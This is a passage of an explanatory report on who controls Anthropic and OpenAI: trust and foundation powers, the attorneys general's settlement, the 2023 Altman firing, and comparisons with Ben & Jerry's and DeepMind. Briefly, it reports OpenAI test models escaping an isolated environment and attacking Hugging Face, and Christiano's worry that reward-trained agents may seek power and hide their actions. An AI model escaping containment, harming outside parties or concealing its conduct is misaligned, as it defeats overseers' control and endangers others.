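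Press accounts have sometimes made the trust sound stronger than descriptions of its terms suggest. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described it as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 announcement mentions a right to be notified of major actions, which is much weaker than a right to block them. The charter required the trust's consent before its special share could become ordinary stock, but that protects the trust and gives it no say over a model.

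### Changing or ending the trust

For three years, outsiders had to guess how secure the trust was, because Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs it. In early October 2026, loops searched the charter and found no provision letting other stockholders override the trustees. Anthropic had said such a power existed, so loops concluded that it must be in the unpublished agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited the trustees' choice of directors.

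Anthropic's filing of October 26 made many of the governing documents public. Rijo counted 33 exhibits, among them:

- five charter and bylaw documents
- the trust agreement
- the founders' agreement
- an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement
- the two agreements that let Dario Amodei vote the charities' shares

Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including prices and revenue targets.

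After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Outsiders had understood the 2023 design differently. They thought a supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees, which raised the fear that large investors would abolish the trust when it began to cost them money. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote makes that much less likely, because no majority can form against them when they are united.

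The override now depends mainly on Anthropic's seven co-founders, the people the trustees may most need to restrain. Two of them are the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president. If the trustees elected directors who wanted to dismiss Amodei over a dangerous release, he and the other founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust.

The need for employee support is a real obstacle, particularly if staff thought the trustees were right about the danger. But employees who trust the founders, and whose wealth depends on the company, might well side with them. The trust is therefore better protected against outside investors than against founders and staff acting together.

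Anthropic has also planned for Class T disappearing or passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions are a weak safeguard on their own because they leave directors so much freedom.

### Is the trust too weak?

Critics objected that the trust had so much influence over a powerful technology yet operated under undisclosed rules. Bilanz made this complaint four days before the filing. Loops argued that publishing the rules was in the public interest, given Anthropic's stated purpose, and that the company should not have waited for the listing. The filing largely resolves the complaint about the documents, but it does not explain why Anthropic kept them private while asking the public to treat the trust as a safeguard. Outsiders still learn little about the trustees'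 work, such as what advice they give and whether executives follow it.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, and critics complain that the company chose its own overseers. The trustees have elected everyone since, and four of the original five have left, so the founders now have less direct influence over the membership. They may still have some indirect influence, because people tend to choose successors who think as they do. One-year terms also make it easy for a majority of the trustees to drop a colleague who causes trouble. However, self-selection keeps investors from packing the trust, and a public election or government appointment would bring political pressures.

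Anthropic described the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The current trustees come from global health, security policy, economics and physics, and none is mainly known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

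A defender could reply that the trustees' main task is to choose and judge directors, and that people who have led large institutions know how to do that. Bernanke managed a financial crisis in which delay was dangerous and evidence incomplete. Stubbs has led large scientific projects and, Kahn noted, has written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI. Trustees can also ask specialists for advice.

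The reply is fairly convincing for routine appointments. It is weaker for disputes over whether a model is safe to release, because the trustees would have to decide which experts to believe, and many of the best-informed work for Anthropic. The directors the trustees had elected by October came from entertainment, government and medicine, so they don't provide independent expertise in AI research either. Most of the board's knowledge of the field therefore comes from Dario Amodei, whose decisions the other directors are supposed to oversee.

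The trustees choose directors but do not make decisions about models. They still have indirect power, as ordinary stockholders do at almost every company, because executives care a great deal about who can replace the board. A trust that approved each release would need a large technical staff, and it might become a second management team with no responsibility for the results.

Still, if a board makes a bad commercial decision, stockholders can usually recover some of the loss by electing a better board the following year. After a catastrophic release, there might be nothing left to recover. Anthropic justified the trust by the possibility of extreme events, when a slow and indirect power is least useful. Requiring the board to approve every release above a stated level of risk would help, as would giving the trustees advance notice of such releases. Neither change would require the trustees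 to manage the company.

The trustees' legal power to elect a majority of the board is worth little if they hesitate to use it. They took 17 months to elect a majority after gaining the right to do so, then lost it within weeks and left the seat empty for months. They may have had good reasons, since most technology executives do business with Anthropic or compete with it, which makes it hard to find qualified directors without conflicts of interest. But the seat was empty while Anthropic was preparing to go public and the terms of the founders' control were being settled, when a full set of trust-elected directors would have been especially valuable.

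## Who controls OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, legally controls OpenAI. It appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model. Formally, this gives it more power than Anthropic's trustees have. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

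### The nonprofit and its Charter

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The mission does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself, so OpenAI could in principle fulfill it by helping someone else build AGI safely.

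In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

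This stop-and-assist promise is unusual, because few companies tell investors that they might help a competitor. It is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to success. The promise applies only if the rival would finish first, so OpenAI would not have to stop if it expected to win.

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money. The nonprofit managed it, and the mission took precedence over investors' returns. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, as it briefly did with Altman in November 2023.

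OpenAI capped how much investors could earn from the new company. In a hypothetical example, an investor who put in $10 million under a cap of 20 times that sum could receive at most $200 million. If the stake turned out to be worth $1 billion, the other $800 million would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it did not want an incentive to capture value without limit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

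The cap weakened that incentive only for investors who were close to reaching it. Other investors gained from every extra dollar of profit, as ordinary stockholders do. The cap would have mattered most if AGI had produced enormous wealth, because the nonprofit would then have received most of the money.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority stockholder.

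Two state officials could object. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state. Jennings had begun her review in October 2024, when news of a possible conversion came out, and she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser.

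On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI completed the recapitalization, a revised version of the plan, on October 28, 2025. The table summarizes Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three arrangements.

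| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose interests come first | The mission | None; at best, directors balance the public benefit against returns | The mission on safety and security; a balance on other matters |
| Nonprofit's power | Manages the for-profit arm | A minority stockholder's votes | Appoints all directors; can halt releases |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, based on press reports | 26% at closing, plus a warrant |
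| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps not mentioned | Uncapped |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit | No role beyond its other powers |

The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps. In return, it received stock worth about $130 billion and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the details of the old caps, so outsiders cannot check whether the nonprofit got fair value.

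The warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to favour growth. A tenfold rise over 15 years means average growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could bias decisions about when to release models toward speed. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable stake in growth.

### What the attorneys general required

The main terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated the day before the recapitalization. Delaware secured very similar commitments.

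The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock. While it holds that stock, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new stock with the right to vote on directors.

On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. In the hypothetical release from the first section, they would have to ignore the company's $10 billion gain.

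They could still approve that release if they believed its benefits to users outweighed the risk, since the mission is to benefit humanity. They might also argue that delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. The rule therefore removes a bad reason for releasing a model but doesn't require caution.

The memorandum also does not define "safety and security". The phrase clearly covers a decision to release a model that could help people build weapons, but it might not cover lobbying against an AI safety law. Not For Private Gain regretted that the mission-only duty does not explicitly extend to such lobbying.

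The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must also give the committee, by contract, an effective right to approve actions relating to safety and security. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

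The memorandum gives California's attorney general several ways to keep watch:

- at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new company mission or weaker Class N rights
- outside experts to review those transactions, at the Foundation's expense
- quarterly meetings with senior company staff, and twice-yearly access to members of a Foundation board committee
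- a public report from the company, at least annually, on its progress toward the mission

An attorney general who receives notice of a harmful change cannot veto it, but has time to go to court. The attorneys general can also act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission. Members of the public have no comparable right. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety.

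#### The mission and the Charter since the settlement

The memorandum left the nonprofit's legal mission unchanged and gave the company the same one. The directors' duties follow the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI removed the word "safely" when it restructured, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the settlement's first year, repeats the charge. This common complaint is somewhat misleading, because the new wording may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities but does not release the directors from any of their duties.

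The Charter has less legal protection. The company must publish it as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called one of the key concessions. But the stop-and-assist promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain concluded that it does not legally bind the company. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the promise out of new principles it published in April 2026, although the Charter is still on its website.

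The promise could soon matter. In August 2026, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right about how close AGI is, some rivals may already have a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. OpenAI has said little about how it would decide whether to help one of them.

### How the Foundation could lose control

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N stock, but the directors would have to justify this as serving the mission and would probably have to notify the attorney general first.

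Other stockholders can remove directors, but they cannot choose the replacements. Removal takes two-thirds of the stockholder vote, and the other stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Suppose each share carries one vote, everybody votes and the Foundation opposes the removal with its original 26%. The fraction of the remaining votes needed is:

66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90%

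In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22% if all of that money bought new shares. The other stockholders would then need about 86% of their votes to remove directors, and each further sale of new shares makes removal easier. Investors still could not install their own directors, but they could remove those who cost them money. That threat may make directors less willing to delay a profitable model.

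A stock market listing would dilute the Foundation's stake again. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). The Foundation's Class N control does not depend on the size of its stake, so it should survive a listing unless OpenAI changes the terms. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that this control and the SSC's contractual rights would survive.

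### How OpenAI decides on a release

Suppose OpenAI's executives want to release a dangerous model next week, like Anthropic's in the earlier example. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the model first. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides.

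The SSC can stop the release even if the chief executive approves it, without persuading the company's board or replacing any directors. Anthropic's trustees would need the support of four directors, and finding new ones could take months. OpenAI's arrangement is therefore much better suited to an emergency.

If the executives ignored the committee, the company would breach its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation could sue or remove the company's directors, and an attorney general could go to court to enforce the settlement. The executives would be unlikely to keep their defiance secret, so they would probably obey a direct order from the committee.

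The committee is more likely to fail by learning of a problem too late. Its members are part-time directors who depend on the company for information. Kolter's right to see what the company's board sees does not help if employees never tell the board about the problem. A model can also do harm during testing, before anyone asks to release it. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, but it would need to follow the company's work closely to use that authority in time.

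#### Known uses of the power

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that its requests for more data before its final review had also caused delays on many other occasions. He said he had met no pushback.

This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. How much more is unclear, because the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays were short and did little commercial harm. A delay of several months while a competitor was gaining customers would be a much stronger test.

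### The first year under the settlement

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the commitments. It rated five as met and presumed another eight were, generally because it had seen no sign of a breach. It considered three potentially broken. The other four were only partly met, impossible to judge or not yet due. The large number of presumptions mainly reflects how little outsiders can check. The reviewers work for advocacy groups and had opposed OpenAI's original plan, but they gave OpenAI credit where they could, including for Kolter's delays.

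Two of the three doubtful ratings concern safety oversight. The reviewers questioned whether OpenAI was putting the mission first after an incident it disclosed in July 2026, in which models under test escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".

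Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. If nobody did, the committee could not use its power to intervene when OpenAI needed it to. If it knew, it apparently let the tests continue. OpenAI says the committee will oversee the company's investigation, which is appropriate but does not show what the committee knew at the time.

The reviewers also doubted that the Foundation had the resources to oversee the company. The company must provide any staff and technology the Foundation reasonably requests, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement. But the reviewers found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking.

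The memorandum only requires the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably asks for, so *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the requirement when it treats proper staffing of the SSC as part of it. If the committee lacks staff, its members may not have asked for them, which would be more the Foundation's failure than the company's.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave OpenAI's view of the division of labour at the same trial where Kolter testified. He said that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain argued that this ignored the Foundation's duty to oversee safety. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role. Still, his description is surprising, because the Foundation he leads has the power to halt a release.

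### The same people on both boards

The nine directors who sit on both boards must serve the mission at the Foundation, but at the company they must balance it against stockholders' returns, except on safety and security. If they thought the company's board was putting profit first, they would have to discipline a board that includes them.

Some overlap is useful, because directors who know the business are harder to mislead. The settlement also requires annual training on the two sets of duties, though the company's own compliance officer helps provide it. But training cannot make nine people independent judges of their own decisions. Anthropic's trustees have weaker powers, but they do not sit on the board whose members they choose.

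Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. In September, Not For Private Gain counted six directors with such ties on the Foundation's board, which then had ten members. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has more than $2 billion invested in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

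The settlement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only executive on the board, so OpenAI meets the requirement if "independent" is defined narrowly to mean not an executive. A director who is a customer does not have the same interests as a stockholder, but may still want the newest model as soon as possible.

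#### Paul Christiano's appointment

The settlement gave the Foundation a year to add a second director who, like Kolter, served only the nonprofit. On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and has the AI safety expertise that the trust now largely lacks.

California's version of the requirement refers to a "current" director, which might have required moving an existing member off the company's board. Delaware's version only requires that two directors serve the nonprofit alone. *OpenAI Report Card* agrees that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but says it looked like a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. It may have been, but that would not make Christiano less qualified.

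Christiano (2026) gave his own reasons that day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He described these estimates as rough personal beliefs and based them on two concerns.

Christiano raised two concerns. One was that AI may soon automate AI research. Better AI researchers would build still better ones, and he thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade or so. The other was that companies train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

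Christiano does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined OpenAI because he believes it could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he said that joining was not an endorsement of its safety practices. He asked people to judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

His appointment makes the committee less likely to miss a technical problem or approve a weak safety case without argument. He has also stated his views so publicly that his resignation would attract attention. But he is only one member, and any members other than him and Kolter also sit on the company's board and so have duties to the company.

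### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued its leaders in 2024, when he also owned a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breach of charitable trust, saying they had taken the $38 million he donated and built a business that abandoned the nonprofit's mission. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning they had unfairly profited at his expense, and accused Microsoft of helping.

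Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's board and an end to its for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's leaders replied that he had demanded control of the company, stopped funding it when they refused, and sued only after starting a rival.

The outcome depended on when Musk knew enough to sue. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, California allows three years for a charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in federal court on August 5, 2024, so the cut-off dates were in August 2021 and August 2022. He testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about the move toward a for-profit since at least 2017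 and had pushed for it himself.

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims.

The jurors did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust or whether the company still served its mission. They also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted.

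The jurors rejected Musk's timeline, but their verdict does not support what either side said about OpenAI's mission. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "not facts", and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity".

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had suggested the appeal would be difficult to win. Even if he won, the appeals court would probably rule only on the timing and send the rest back for another trial. The settlement with the attorneys general does not depend on his case, and they could still sue if the Foundation neglected its mission.

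## What happened when boards tried to put the mission first?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back five days later. The directors reversed their decision because nearly all the staff threatened to leave and OpenAI's largest investor offered to hire them, not because a court or regulator required it. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and the AI laboratory DeepMind also sought protection from their owners and failed, for different reasons.

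### Five days at OpenAI

The nonprofit directors who controlled OpenAI in 2023 chose their own successors. They had no duty to make money for investors, whom OpenAI had advised to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reconstructs the events from press reports. The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, its chair; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. The last four, the smallest possible majority, backed Altman's dismissal.

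At noon on Friday, November 17, they told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Their public statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman, who was not on the call, resigned in protest. Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit company's equity and had committed up to $13 billion, but it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

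Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors did the same, and OpenAI's senior managers joined Altman in negotiating with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was probably legally right, because a charity's directors serve its purpose, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

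On Sunday, November 19, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. They told staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees.

On Monday, about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter saying they would go to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

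The board yielded on Wednesday, November 22. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, a right it gave up in 2024 amid antitrust concerns.

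The staff also had a lot of money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive. After the firing, investors began pulling out of such deals and considered valuing the shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The sale closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation had therefore become worth:

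$1 million × (80 ÷ 29) ≈ $2.8 million

### Was the firing about safety?

Accounts conflict on what role safety played. The board's public statement concerned honesty and did not mention safety. Toner later said the goal had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". Press reports cited by Fried and Reiter describe directors who thought Altman was rushing products to market and telling them too little. For example, they learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

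The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. The firm blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but his conduct did not require it. Outsiders have seen only this summary, and the directors who commissioned the review took office in the deal that brought Altman back. But former directors gave similar evidence in 2026, testifying around the time of the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

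The accounts are easier to reconcile than they appear. Part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them about risks, so a chief executive they cannot believe is a safety problem even when no particular model is dangerous. There is no good public evidence that the board was trying to stop a specific release, so the episode shows more about whether such a board can remove a chief executive than about whether it can hold back a model.

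### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give an independent board authority over the ice cream maker's social mission and brand. Nine of the 11 seats went to directors who chose their own successors, and Unilever filled the other two. The board could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all employees ultimately reported.

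Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disputes private for about 20 years. Then, in July 2021, the board decided to end sales in territory that Israel had occupied since 1967 because it considered those sales inconsistent with the company's values. Over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, seven Republican senators urged Unilever to reverse the decision, and the licensee sued.

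Unilever bypassed the directors without removing them. In June 2022, it settled with the licensee by permanently transferring the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory under Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had wanted to end those sales and now had no way to stop them. They sued, and in a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken those promises.

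In 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Magnum set a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors that counted their past service, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026, only the parent company's two appointees were left. The former directors have challenged the new rules in court.

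Estimates of the cost to Unilever should be read with caution. Fried and Reiter say its market value fell very quickly by almost $10 billion, but they acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino puts the drop at $20–26 billion over the following months, when even more unrelated events could have affected the share price. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he and Reiter discuss.

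### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind never obtained legal power independent of Google. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, but as owner it could decide how much influence the board had. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a form used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

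Google could refuse without public pressure or a boardroom fight because it funded DeepMind's expensive research. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of about £477 million, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. According to the Journal, co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

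DeepMind's founders might have gained some leverage by threatening to leave with their researchers, as OpenAI's staff later did. But they would have needed another source of money and computing power, and any company able to supply both would probably have wanted control too. Their experience suggests that founders should settle the terms of independence before they sell.

### Why the boards lost

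Fried and Reiter describe the directors of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's as "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who can override investors but do not answer to them. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs money and the guardians will give in to those who provide it. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot replace them, and nobody can reward them for results when a mission such as benefiting humanity has no agreed measure. They may therefore harm both investors and their own mission.

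The paper calls this "Ben & Jerry's risk". At Ben & Jerry's, the sales that the directors opposed became permanent. At OpenAI, Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left. Sutskever and Murati, whom the press considered especially concerned about safety, later left to start competitors.

Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians. Their example is Anthropic's trust as it stood in April 2026. They expect guardians who fear the switch to behave reasonably, and they think investors would be unlikely to use it when humanity was really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism. That is optimistic, because investors may sincerely disagree with the guardians about whether the danger is real, especially if the warning threatens their returns.

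The cases support the warning better than the remedy. OpenAI's investors had no kill switch, yet most of the directors were gone within five days. Magnum forced out the independent board at Ben & Jerry's by rewriting its bylaws, although a court may still rule against the move. In both cases the directors were much less secure than their legal powers suggested. OpenAI's board took an alarming risk with investors' money, but the later share sale suggests they lost little or nothing. Two failures among three companies is also a very small sample.

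*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) interprets the Ben & Jerry's story the opposite way, blaming a parent company that nobody could restrain. It calls for obligations similar to fiduciary duties to protect such subsidiaries. The facts fit this interpretation at least as well. The directors' decision backfired because Unilever could transfer the Israeli business without their consent. Directors with more power might have hurt Unilever more, but they would have been more likely to achieve their own aim.

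#### Staff and suppliers with shares

The Harvard Law Review chapter starts from "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the way companies gradually abandon their social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to raise profits by polluting. Each small stockholder may dislike the plan but sells anyway, knowing that one holding will not decide the outcome. Directors who see this coming adopt the polluting strategy themselves to avoid a takeover.

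*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against stockholders but overlooked a greater danger from what it calls "superstakeholders", the skilled employees and technology suppliers to whom they gave large stakes. A company can keep working when an ordinary investor sells, but it might not if an engineer or a cloud provider leaves. Start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay such people without offering shares. Those shares also encourage risk, because a dangerous bet that pays off could make someone with stock very rich, while someone who earns only a salary would gain little.

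OpenAI's directors had legal control of the company but did not control most of what it needed to function. Much of Microsoft's investment reportedly took the form of computing credits. A few months before the board fired him, Altman said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft could offer the staff both jobs and computers, so they could credibly threaten to leave and rebuild much of OpenAI elsewhere. That might have left the directors in legal control of a company with almost no employees.

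Threats to resign also reinforce one another, much as withdrawals do in a bank run. An engineer who leaves alone gives up unsold shares while the company carries on. Once most colleagues have signed a letter threatening to leave, staying becomes riskier than leaving, because shares in a company without staff may be worthless. This helps explain why the letter reached 700 signatures so quickly, and why even people who doubted Altman might have signed.

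Some employees were probably loyal to Altman or angry about a decision the board had barely explained, so the signatures do not prove that greed decided the matter. The chapter says it can only speculate about what happened. Its theory also explains the other cases less well. Ben & Jerry's faced politicians, pension funds and a hostile owner, and DeepMind's founders faced an owner that said no.

The chapter proposes two ways to weaken the incentive:

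- **Pay tied to safety.** Employees would receive more shares if the company met safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. But safety is hard to measure, and such awards usually run for about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. An outside body similar to Anthropic's trust would be the best judge of whether the company had met its goals.
- **Debt tied to the mission.** Investors could lend at low interest and receive shares if the founders abandoned the mission. Another kind of bond would require no repayment if the company met its social goals. Either would give the company cash to pay staff and suppliers, so that it could hand out fewer shares. The obstacle is finding enough lenders who care about the mission.

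Both ideas would help a little, but neither alone would have changed the events of November 2023. Shares tied to safety goals could also have become worthless if OpenAI had collapsed, so staff would still have had a strong reason to want Altman back. The debt would have had to replace billions of dollars from ordinary investors and suppliers.

#### Tallarita's case for regulation

Within weeks of the firing, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that AI companies need so much cash that even creative structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive. In a passage quoted by Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he added that once AI becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". In his view, good governance could help during a transition,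 but governments would have to regulate catastrophic risks, as they do with nuclear weapons and biological hazards.

DeepMind's experience fits this argument best, because the parent that funded it also set the limits on its independence. The OpenAI case supports it too. A regulator that forbade a dangerous activity at every company would take away much of the staff's leverage, since they could not escape the rule by moving to Microsoft. Legislatures are slow and officials know less than the companies do, but regulation can bind a whole industry, which no single board can do. Fried and Reiter accept a similar limit on their own subject, since less cautious rivals may take up a profitable project that one company gives up for its mission.

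### Would it happen again?

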